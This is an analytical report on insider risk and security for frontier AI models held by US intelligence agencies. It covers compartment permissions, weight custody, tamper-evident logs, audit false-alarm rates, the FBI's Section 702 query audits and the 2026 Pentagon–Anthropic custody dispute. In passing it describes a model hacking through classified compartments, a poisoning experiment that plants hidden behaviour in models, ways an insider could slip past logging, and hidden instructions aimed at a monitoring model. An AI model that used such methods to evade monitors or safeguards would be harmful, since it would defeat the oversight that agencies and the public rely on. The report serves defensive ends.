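The simplest failure occurs when the search tool uses its own permissions instead of the analyst's. It can then find a report in a compartment the analyst has no access to and pass it to the model, which includes the contents in its answer. The analyst may not know that a rule has been broken. The system can prevent this by checking the analyst's permissions before the search returns anything. Instructing the model to withhold restricted material is much weaker protection, because a cleverly worded question may still extract it.

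It is harder to protect information that a model can infer by combining files the analyst is allowed to read. Suppose one database records an officer's travel, another lists cash payments, and a third contains reports from an unnamed source. None of them identifies the source, but a model that compares dates and cities might. Executive Order 13526 already lets US officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something that needs protection. But that rule was written for compilations that one person assembles and another can review, and a model may produce a new compilation with every answer.

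An agency can limit this by restricting how many databases one query can search, or by having a person review answers that draw on several sensitive sources. Both measures make the tool less useful, since finding connections across files is one of the main reasons to buy it. The pressure to share information predates AI. The NSA, in its reply to the 2016 audit, mentioned a policy shift towards "need to share versus need to know" among the changes that had complicated its work.

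Fine-tuning also makes compartments harder to enforce, because permissions can't be checked within a model's weights as they can for each file in a database. If an agency trains a model on reports from five compartments, its answers to any user may contain traces of any of them. The safe course is to limit its use to people with access to all five. Training a separate model for each compartment avoids that restriction but creates more sets of weights to guard. For most purposes, it is probably better to let the model read files without training on them, as Microsoft said its GPT-4 installation did, and to control which files it can read for each user.

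### A model that can break through the walls

Many compartments on a shared network exist only as software permissions, and a model that is good at hacking may find ways around them. On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

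Many people on social media took this to mean that Mythos had hacked the NSA. On 23 June AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) quoted an unnamed US official who said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had been running a test together. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. CNA's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* said that the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment and that Reuters could not immediately verify the account.

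The two versions differ considerably, because finding a flaw is only a step towards breaking in, and many flaws are useless to an attacker. Shashank Joshi, the Economist journalist whose article spread Warner's remark, later said it would be a mistake to read it literally. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, he thought the result must have depended on other tools and very particular conditions. Warner was also using the story to argue for mandatory testing of new models. The official's narrower account is safer to rely on, even though it comes from one anonymous person.

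It is unclear from either account whether the flaws were in the barriers between compartments, or what access the testers had at the start. Their starting access matters a great deal for insider risk, because a model that can break in only with an ordinary user's login is of little use to an outsider, but every analyst has such a login.

If the official's account is right, the grades of access are less separate than they look. Someone allowed to query a hacking model with its safeguards off might use it to find a flaw that gives them administrator privileges, then reach the weights. The risk is greater if the model can run code on the network, not just suggest it. An agency can reduce the risk by running such a model on a physically separate network, away from other compartments and the servers that store the model's weights.

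Restricting Mythos alone would not solve the problem. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the administration in a letter that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, AP reported. The signatories wanted the restrictions lifted, so they had a reason to play down the difference. But many said they regularly used other models for security audits. Agencies can use these models to find flaws in their own systems, as they did in this test, but that helps only if they fix the flaws before an insider finds them.

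### Emergencies and delays

Strict rules need an exception for emergencies, and insiders can abuse that exception. Organisations often keep an emergency account with wide powers, sometimes called a "break-glass" account. Its password might be kept in a sealed envelope or a digital vault. Any use of the account should alert several people at once and lead to a review the next day, and the access should expire within hours.

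For a frontier model, the emergency account can have much narrower powers than an ordinary administrator's. If the system fails overnight during a military crisis, one engineer may need to restart it alone or switch analysts to an existing spare copy. It is hard to think of a crisis in which one person urgently needs to copy the weights to a new place. The emergency account should therefore allow an engineer to restart the model and restore analysts' access, but not to export the weights. Switching the model off should never require a second person, because a mistaken shutdown is easier to reverse than a theft.

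A two-person rule also requires more staff. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes a little over four people working 40 hours each, or about five with holidays and sickness. Keeping two on duty takes about ten, so an agency that wants two custodians present around the clock can't cut its list of custodians much below that unless it closes the secure area at night or lets them approve requests from elsewhere. All ten need high-level clearances, which often take many months to get, and enough technical knowledge to understand what they are approving.

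Ordinary users such as analysts should hardly notice a two-person rule, because they can query the model without a second person's approval. Exports of the weights should be rare enough that a one-day delay does little harm. Engineers who fine-tune models or repair servers several times a day would be delayed most, and are also the most likely to start approving each other's requests without reading them. An agency can reduce that risk by requiring a second approval only for the few actions that could expose or alter the weights.

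## What can logging and audit detect?

Analysts can query a model without anyone else's approval, so an agency mostly has to find misuse afterwards in its records. Records also help against copying, because the people who can reach the weights are best placed to bypass the other controls. In past thefts, some logs were missing, others went unread, and one thief could reportedly read the logs himself. An agency therefore has to decide what to record, who should hold the records and who will have time to read them.

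### What a useful log contains

An ordinary server log records the account, the time and the machine. It could show that an analyst used the model at three in the afternoon, but not that the analyst asked about a former partner. The table lists what a fuller log would include.

| Event | What to record | What an auditor could find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A question | The person, the time, the full question and answer, and the case or order that justifies it | A search for a former partner |
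| The model's own actions | Every search it ran, file it opened and program it started | An answer that drew on a compartment the user can't enter |
| Settings | Model version, standing instructions, whether safeguards were on | An unapproved change to the instructions |
| Changes to the model | Training data and its origin, the approver, and a fingerprint of the weights before and after | Doctored training examples |
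| Access to weights and keys | Every read, copy and key release, with the names of both approvers | An export under the name of a routine backup |
| Permissions | Who gave what to whom, and when it expires | An administrator restoring their own rights |
| The log itself | Who searched, read or exported it | An insider checking whether anyone is suspicious |

The justification is the least reliable entry in the log because the user writes it and can lie. An auditor can still compare it with the cases the user is working on, and a written lie is evidence of intent.

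*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists tamper-proof logging and auditable records of where training data came from among the basic protections against secret changes to a model. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. One person could slip that many into a training set, and the change would be very hard to find later by examining the weights.

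Storing all this text is cheap. If 50,000 people each ask 20 questions a day, and each question and its answer total 500 words, the agency collects 500 million words a day. That is about three gigabytes, or less than a terabyte in a working year. But keeping up with it at 250 words a minute would take more than 4,000 full-time readers.

If the company hosts the model, its servers may hold much of this record, unless its contract with the agency bars it from keeping one.

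### How a tamper-evident log works

An administrator who controls a server can usually edit its log. A tamper-evident log lets someone else detect such an edit, though it doesn't prevent it. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short number that serves as its fingerprint. With a good hash function, changing one letter produces a very different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one.

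Suppose an administrator copies a model's weights one morning:

1. At 9:00 an analyst asks a question. The system writes entry 1 and calculates its fingerprint.
2. At 9:05 the administrator copies the weights. The system writes entry 2, which includes the fingerprint of entry 1, and calculates a fingerprint for the whole of entry 2.
3. At 9:10 another analyst asks a question. Entry 3 includes the fingerprint of entry 2, and so on down the log.
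4. At 9:15 the system sends the latest fingerprint and the number of entries to a separate body, whose computers the administrator can't reach.

That evening the administrator changes entry 2 to "routine restart". The fingerprint of entry 2 no longer matches the one inside entry 3. The administrator can quickly fix this by recalculating entry 3 and every entry after it. But the recalculated fingerprint for 9:15 then differs from the one the separate body received, which the administrator can't change without an accomplice there. Deleting the last few entries would also be detected, because the entry count would be too low.

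The administrator can still rewrite any entry logged since the last transfer. The system should therefore send each entry about access to weights and keys immediately. It should also send the full text, because a fingerprint can prove that somebody altered an entry but can't restore the original. For analysts' questions, a fingerprint may be enough, and it reveals almost nothing about their content.

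A variant arranges the fingerprints in a tree, so an auditor can confirm that one entry belongs to a log of a billion entries by checking about 30 fingerprints, without seeing any other entry. Public registers of website security certificates use this method. It would suit an agency whose auditors don't all have access to every compartment.

These measures don't ensure that the entries are true or complete. If somebody uses a colleague's password, the log will record the wrong name. If somebody copies the disks with a maintenance tool that doesn't write log entries, the chain of fingerprints will still be intact, but the log won't show the copying. An agency can detect that a log has stopped by having the system write an entry every minute, but it can't detect events that the system wasn't set up to record.

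### What US agencies must already monitor

Executive Order 13587, the 2011 order on insider threat programmes, followed Chelsea Manning's disclosure of classified files to WikiLeaks. It covers every agency that operates or uses classified networks. Under the national minimum standards of November 2012, each agency must give its insider threat staff access to personnel and security records, train its employees, and monitor what users do on all its classified networks. Pistillo and colleagues would like the government to adapt this monitoring, along with other established measures, for AI models.

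A 2014 directive from the Committee on National Security Systems calls for monitoring tools that can record keystrokes, capture screens, keep the contents of emails and chats, and track files as users copy them. An agency therefore already has a legal basis for recording everything its analysts type into a model.

Tools that record keystrokes were designed to monitor a person at a computer. If an analyst types one question and the model responds by running 40 searches on a server, the keystroke record contains only the question. To record the searches as well, the agency has to build logging into the system around the model.

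Most public audits of compliance are old. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that only three of the six parts of the Defense Department it examined had worked out what normal activity on their networks looked like. Unusual activity is hard to spot without that baseline. The 2016 audit of the NSA's reforms found similar gaps between plans and practice. After Jack Teixeira's arrest in 2023, the Defense Secretary ordered a new office to oversee user activity monitoring across the department, which suggests that coverage was still uneven 12 years after the executive order.

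A bill from September 2026, S. 5601, would extend reporting duties to the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the suppliers would have to describe their access controls and insider threat measures, recertify the information at least every 90 days, and report acute national security risks within 72 hours. The bill had only reached committee by October. The Defense Department would learn more about its vendors' engineers, but because the bill is aimed at companies, it wouldn't add to what the department records about its own staff.

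### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 5 of an agency's 50,000 users are misusing a model, and its monitoring software flags 90 percent of wrongdoers and 1 percent of everyone else, which would be very good for a tool of this kind. One pass through the logs would flag four or five of the wrongdoers and about 500 innocent people, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be genuine.

If the agency runs the same software on the 50 people who have access to the weights, it produces about one false alarm every two passes. The table compares the two groups, assuming that each custodian has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a thief (as in the earlier two-person rule calculation) and that an investigator needs four hours to check an alarm.

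| | 50,000 users | 50 people with access to weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected wrongdoers | 5 | 0.05 |
| True alarms per pass | 4.5 | 0.045 |
| False alarms per pass | 500 | 0.5 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 0.9% | 8% |
| Investigators' time per pass | About 2,000 hours | About 2 hours |

An alarm about a custodian is still probably false, but close audit works for the small group because investigators have time to check every alarm, even every week. For the large group, a single pass takes one person about a year. Most of that time goes on innocent people, and investigators who have cleared 100 in a row may not check the next one carefully.

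Better software offers limited help. For half of the alarms in the large group to be true, it could wrongly flag only about 1 innocent user in 11,000. Agencies can also run a second test on everyone the first one flags. If the second test is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, about four wrongdoers and five innocent people remain flagged. In practice the mistakes are usually related. For example, an analyst who has just moved to an unusual assignment will look odd on both tests.

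The agency hardly needs detection software to monitor the custodians. If each of the 50 performs ten actions a week that touch weights, keys or permissions, one auditor can read the 500 resulting log entries in about a week, at five minutes each. The agency can therefore review every access to the weights, but for ordinary use it has to sample or concentrate on risky categories, such as questions about named citizens and sessions with the safeguards off.

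### What the NSA's inspector general found

Agencies were auditing searches of surveillance databases long before they had frontier models. Searching a database is a lot like querying a model, in that the user has legitimate access, a query takes seconds, and whether it is proper depends mostly on the reason for it.

In September 2013 the NSA's inspector general, George Ellard, wrote to Senator Charles Grassley about staff who had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems. He listed 12 substantiated cases since January 2003, two open investigations and one allegation under review. Several of the cases involved partners or former partners. On his first day with access to the system in 2005, a member of the military searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend. An audit caught him four days later.

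The agency discovered other cases by luck. One employee listened to the calls of women abroad between 1998 and 2003, and the agency found out after one of the women told a colleague that she suspected it. Several people confessed, some during polygraph tests years after the event.

Twelve cases in a decade is very few for an agency with tens of thousands of staff. Either very few people misused the systems or the NSA missed many who did, and the letter doesn't show which. The confessions show that audit missed at least some of the misuse. According to POGO, a US watchdog group, a declassified report by the NSA's inspector general found that the agency had not finished building a system to prevent improper searches for Americans in its intelligence data.

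### The FBI's searches under Section 702

The best public evidence on auditing insiders comes from the FBI. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of selected foreigners abroad, through American companies, without a court order for each target. The collected data includes messages from Americans who were in touch with those foreigners. FBI staff can search the FBI's share of this data by name, phone number or email address. They must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting the search will find some, and keep the search no broader than necessary.

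The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) describes how often staff broke these rules. Justice Department lawyers, who review samples of the searches, noticed a sharp rise in violations from about 2016. In 2018 the court that supervises the programme ruled that the FBI's practice violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. The court also noted that the FBI, unlike the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center, did not make its staff write down why a search for an American was justified, which made its searches harder to audit.

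The FBI began to require justifications in 2019 but let staff pick one from a menu. Violations continued, and in 2020 and 2021 the reviewers found searches for people arrested during protests, for members of Congress, and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The court doubted that choosing from a menu amounted to a written statement of facts, and in autumn 2021 the FBI made staff explain each search in their own words.

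Many of the FBI's violations of the rules for searching Section 702 data were mistakes. Its software included that data in every search unless the user opted out, so some people searched it without knowing. Others misunderstood the legal standard. Staff could also run thousands of searches as one batch with a single justification, so one bad decision produced thousands of violations. Audit was good at finding these mistakes because they recurred across many entries, and the FBI could then fix the software. A careful insider who runs one improper search with a plausible excuse doesn't leave such a pattern.

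In April 2024 Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. It requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve almost every FBI search for an American in advance, and the Justice Department to audit every one within 180 days. The table shows how many such searches the FBI reported, with the main changes to the rules. The figures for 2021 and 2022 are from The Record, and the later ones are from the annual transparency report by ODNI (2026). All the figures include both proper and improper searches, and each year runs from December to November.

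| Year | Reported searches for Americans | Main changes during the year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Software leaves out Section 702 data by default; lawyers approve batches of 100 or more |
| 2022 | 119,383 | FBI's deputy director approves searches for politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Staff write the justification before searching; lawyers approve every batch |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Approval in advance for almost every search, and an audit of every search |
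| 2025 | 7,413 | None on this scale |

### Better conduct, less use or different counting

The FBI's count of Section 702 queries fell by more than 99 percent between 2021 and 2024. The FBI used to count every search and now counts each search term once a year, however many people use it. The table uses the new method throughout, so the change in counting doesn't explain the fall. Under the old method, the 2021 figure was as high as 3.4 million and the 2022 figure was about 200,000, according to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*. Comparing either figure with a recent one overstates the fall.

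Most of the fall happened between 2021 and 2022, after the FBI changed its default settings and restricted batch searches. The government says about 1.9 million of the 2021 searches came from a few large batches on possible victims of foreign hackers. Neither fact is much evidence of whether individual agents had become more careful about following the rules.

The audit results are better evidence of improved conduct. The inspector general found that the widespread violations of earlier years had apparently stopped, and that most of the remaining violations were administrative errors such as typing mistakes. PCLOB, the US government's privacy and civil liberties board, credited advance approval with helping to reduce violations. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet from March, reports that 98.9 percent of the searches reviewers checked complied with the rules. At that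 rate, about 80 of the 7,413 searches in 2025 would have broken them.

Staff also seem to be using the database less than they should. Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the inspector general they were very worried that agents were not running searches that might reveal a threat. Some blamed "audit fatigue", meaning the burden of getting approvals and the fear of discipline for a search later found unjustified. The inspector general did not investigate the causes, so this explanation is anecdotal, but it is consistent with ODNI's, which attributes the low figures partly to "individual caution".

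The biggest problem with the figures is that they leave out searches the FBI didn't log. In August 2024 Justice Department lawyers learned of an "advanced filter function" in the FBI's software. An agent reading a foreign target's messages could choose a name from a list of people in contact with the target and see that person's communications. The FBI did not treat this as a search, so it probably obtained no approval, and it neither counted nor audited the results. The tool stayed in use until early 2025, and the Justice Department told the court that it had no historical data to check what agents had done. Just Security argues for requiring a warrant, but its conclusion that the true totals for 2024 and 2025 are unknown is hard to dispute.

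The problem may not be over. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, says press reports describe a classified court opinion from March 2026. The opinion reportedly found that the FBI was using another filtering tool in the same way and that the NSA and CIA had similar tools. The government has not published the opinion.

Conduct probably improved in the searches that the FBI logged. The fall in search totals is poor evidence of this, because it also reflects new default settings, more cautious staff and the use of a tool that did not log searches. The inspector general had only a year of data after the 2024 reforms and declined to conclude that the problems were over.

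An AI model could easily cause the same problem as the filter. The statute defines a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve communications. An analyst who asks a model to summarise a target's contacts has typed no American's name, yet the model may open and summarise Americans' messages. Lawyers could argue for months about whether that counts as a query, as they did over the filter. An agency can avoid the argument by logging whose communications any tool or model opens.

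### The law in late 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the court approved a one-year certification in March, which the Brennan Center calculates allows collection until 17 March 2027. The court approves the search rules in the same process, so those rules presumably remain in force until then.

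Supporters want to revive the law through the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes office. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include the law in the defence bill.

KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) describes an earlier bill that would have changed how agencies audit searches. The bill, which passed the House in April but died in the Senate, would have required a written justification to ODNI for each search and allowed up to five years in prison for intentional misuse. Sending the justifications to ODNI would have put a copy outside the agency that ran the search, and a tamper-evident log also depends on an outside copy.

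### What close monitoring costs

Staff who know that their agency records everything they type may hesitate to report wrongdoing. An analyst might want to ask a model whether an instruction is lawful, or to get its help drafting a complaint to the inspector general. The 2011 order protects lawful whistleblowing, but that does little to reassure an analyst whose managers can read the draft. An agency can reduce the problem by keeping managers out of the logs and letting staff contact the inspector general through a channel it doesn't monitor.

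The log is also worth stealing, because a year of analysts' questions would show what an agency knows, what it is trying to find out and whom it suspects, across every compartment. It would fit on a pocket-sized drive, by the estimate above. A similar theft, discovered in 2015, took background investigation records on more than 21 million people from the US federal personnel office. The office had collected the records to decide whom to trust, but they also exposed its employees' weaknesses to the thieves. Encrypting each compartment's log with a separate key and deleting old entries would both limit the loss. But investigators may need old entries, since insiders such as Snowden and Schulte went unnoticed for about a year. A reasonable compromise is to keep the short record of access to weights for many years and delete the text of ordinary questions sooner.

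Auditors may also lack the time to read the logs an agency collects. The FBI's internal audit office has consistently had more than a dozen vacancies, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, and its head resigned in April 2025 after learning that the bureau would abolish the post. The office and the Justice Department's lawyers were both reviewing every search for an American, which the inspector general thought might be wasteful. The lawyers can review them all because the FBI uses about 140 search terms a week (7,413 a year), down from about 57,000 a week in 2021. Full audit became practical only after that drop, and a busy agency's analysts might ask a model a million questions a day.

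An AI model can read every question in the log, which would be tedious for a person, compare each one with the analyst's assigned cases and pass the most unusual ones to a human reviewer. For example, it could flag a search for a "suspected courier" that uses the home address of the analyst's former partner.

If a monitoring model wrongly flags 1 percent of a million daily questions, auditors receive 10,000 false alarms a day. To cut that to ten, it would have to wrongly flag no more than one question in 100,000. It would probably work better if it ranked users by their behaviour over several weeks and sent auditors only as many cases as they could check properly.

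A model that reads all the logs also needs access to every compartment, and whoever administers it can tell it what to ignore. An insider might also hide instructions to it in an ordinary-looking question. An agency should therefore choose people to run it who don't run the model it monitors. The agency will have little idea how much misuse it detects unless it tests the arrangement, which it can do by having trusted staff stage harmless misuse and counting how many cases the auditors catch.

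## Should the agency or the company hold the model?

Whoever runs the machines that store a model can usually decide who gets an account, what gets logged and when to switch the model off. A company can keep these powers by hosting the model itself, share them with others in a classified cloud, or give them to the agency. Much of the public evidence on how this works comes from a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, because Anthropic had to explain in court what it could and couldn't do to a model it had supplied.

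### Three arrangements compared

The table shows what is typical of each arrangement, though a contract can change most of it.

| Test | Company hosts | Classified cloud | Agency hosts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who could copy the weights? | Staff of the company and its cloud partner | The same people, plus the classified cloud's staff and perhaps agency administrators | The company's staff, plus the agency's administrators and custodians |
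| Who can see the logs? | The company, unless its contract forbids it; the agency sees what it records itself | The cloud operator and the agency, but perhaps not the company | The agency |
| Who can cut off access? | The company, immediately | The cloud operator or the agency | The agency |
| Who can remove safeguards? | The company | The company before delivery, and afterwards whoever controls the weights | The agency |
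| What happens in a crisis? | The agency depends on the company's servers, spare capacity and willingness | The model can run without the company, but not without the cloud operator | The model can run without any outsider, but the agency has to repair its own faults |

The first row includes the company's staff in every column because a company that hands over a model keeps its own copy. In the earlier two-person calculation, 50 people who could each copy the weights alone gave a yearly theft risk of about 4.9 percent. If those 50 work for the company and an agency installs its own copy with 10 custodians, the risk rises to about 5.8 percent. If five agencies each do this, it rises to about 9.5 percent.

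For a version that the agency has fine-tuned and that exists nowhere else, only the 10 custodians contribute to the risk, which is about 1 percent.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses".

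Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but refused to drop the two that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without restrictions. Together, the threats imply that the company is both essential and a danger to national security.

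About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

The government's written justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain "backdoors". If he was right, the company still had some control over a model on government systems.

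Anthropic replied with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once it has delivered a model it can't access, alter or shut it down, or see what the Pentagon asks. A delivered model doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it. Claude Gov includes a tool that gives each prompt a risk score, but the company can't read the scores and the tool can't block anything.

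Anthropic had therefore given up technical control, and its two restrictions were only promises in a contract. It is still not public who at the cloud providers or the Pentagon could copy the weights.

Michael's memo also accused Anthropic of wanting an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that the company had offered to consider exceptions to its restrictions if the Pentagon called it in real time. A commander would have good reason to dislike that arrangement, but the company was offering to relax a restriction, and the offer gave it no way to stop the model.

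### Two courts, two laws

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process. She also found that the designation did not fit the law Hegseth had cited, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

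Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, and that the majority did not require a bad motive. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor whose restrictions it disliked, even if they were lawful and applied in good faith.

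By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. On this reading, agency custody doesn't remove the legal risk, because the refusals a company trains into a model remain in the weights wherever they are held.

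On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

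Two days later the court had still not decided. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. I found no later ruling.

### How parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5

The Pentagon had worried that Anthropic would cut off its access during an operation. When part of an intelligence agency lost access to an Anthropic model in June 2026, the cause was an order from another part of the government.

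The Commerce Department's order on foreign nationals led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including the NSA, on 12 June. Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the government was concerned about a report by Amazon researchers, who said they had found a way round the safeguards on Fable 5, the version for general users. The NSA was using Mythos 5, which was restricted to vetted groups and already had some of those safeguards removed.

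On 26 June the department let roughly 100 companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, as Quartz (2026) reported, and on 30 June it lifted all the controls. The NSA has therefore probably regained access, although no public report names it among the organisations restored. It may have had some access in the meantime, because some early users kept an older version, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to about 200 organisations including the US government, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

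The episode may also show who held the model. Anthropic told the court that it couldn't shut down a model it had delivered to the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. So if parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 when Anthropic suspended it, they were probably using it on servers that Anthropic or a commercial cloud partner controlled. But the agency could also have switched off its own copy to comply with the order.

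### The case for agency custody

The most practical argument for letting the agency hold the model is continuity. A copy on the NSA's own machines could have kept running through those two weeks, unless the government had ordered the agency to stop as well. An agency with its own servers also doesn't have to compete with a company's other customers for computing capacity. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials opposed giving Mythos to about 70 more companies, partly because the extra demand might limit the government's own access.

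An agency's own servers can still fail. In November 2026 the NSA's internal classified network was down for days. Officials said a cyberattack was not the cause. A model that ran only on that network would presumably have been unavailable too.

Holding the model also lets the agency keep its questions secret. If a company hosts the model, its engineers may be able to see whom the agency suspects and what it doesn't know, and any of them could leak this.

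The argument from democratic authority is that the government should decide on lawful uses of a model, because voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, objects to a vendor reserving control over the lawful uses of a critical military system. Amodei accepted part of this principle, saying publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

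The power of a company's veto depends mostly on whether the customer can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, so Anthropic's refusal could hardly prevent the uses it objected to. The only company that could supply a capability would have much more power, and an agency would have a stronger reason to want its own copy.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in November 2025 that it might make sense for governments to build and own AI infrastructure. Government ownership of the building and chips would solve the capacity problem, but the company could still keep the decryption keys, so the contract would have to specify who controls them.

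An agency can do without the company by using an open-weights model. As Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a government with its own copy of such a model doesn't depend on a vendor's policies, finances or cleared staff, and no vendor can withdraw it. His claim that open models have reached frontier performance is more doubtful. Officials' efforts to get access to Mythos suggest they didn't consider any open model an adequate substitute.

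An agency doesn't need to guard an open model against copying until it trains the model on classified reports. Even before then, it has to protect the model against alteration and log what analysts ask.

### The case for company custody

If the company hosts the model, the agency's own administrators can't copy the weights, alter them or remove their safeguards. An official who wanted an unrestricted version for an improper purpose would have to persuade company employees, who can refuse without losing a government job. There are also fewer copies to protect, and the company has to guard the original anyway.

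Updates also reach users faster when the company holds the model. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported workaround more than 99 percent of the time, according to Nextgov/FCW. A company can add such a filter to its own servers for every customer at once. An agency with its own copy has to install and test the filter itself, which takes longer but lets a second organisation examine each change before it reaches analysts.

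The claim that a company can police how an agency uses the model is much weaker. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought, says that contracts often require zero data retention, meaning that the company must not keep the customer's questions or the model's answers, but it gives no figures for how common this is. According to the court record, Anthropic couldn't see the prompts of one important customer, the Pentagon, at all and had no technical means of enforcing its policy.

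A company that hosts the model under a zero-data-retention contract can still run an automatic filter on each question before deleting it. The filter may stop an obvious request for something the contract forbids, but it probably won't recognise when an analyst is looking up a former partner. The FBI's improper searches came to light because reviewers could examine records of past searches, and the company would have no such records.

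An agency has good reason to insist that the company keep no record of its questions, since such an archive would be an excellent target for spies. One compromise is to give the company only cryptographic hashes of the agency's usage log, so that it could later check whether the agency had altered its records. An inspector with access to the full log would still have to look for misuse.

A hosting company's power lies mainly in refusing in advance, by training the model to decline certain tasks, withholding the next version or ending the contract. Outsiders may still find it hard to judge how effective a safeguard is. When OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly told his staff that the deal's "safety layer" was "safety theater". He was describing a competitor on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer, so his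 remark is weak evidence about OpenAI's safeguards.

### Which custodian is safer?

Leading AI companies are reportedly at or just below SL3, the first RAND security level that covers insiders, and they are hiring from intelligence agencies to improve their security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and former NSA director Paul Nakasone sits on OpenAI's board.

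AI companies need help from former intelligence officers to guard against infiltration. Anthropic wrote in a stock market filing that people had sought jobs there under false identities, and warned that foreign states and competitors could put pressure on employees after they joined. Former intelligence officers know how outsiders recruit insiders, but they can't bring the government's background records with them. If many of a company's security staff come from the agency it serves, the company may also become a less independent check on that agency.

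Agencies have the background investigations and accredited rooms that companies lack, but these did not stop Snowden or Schulte.

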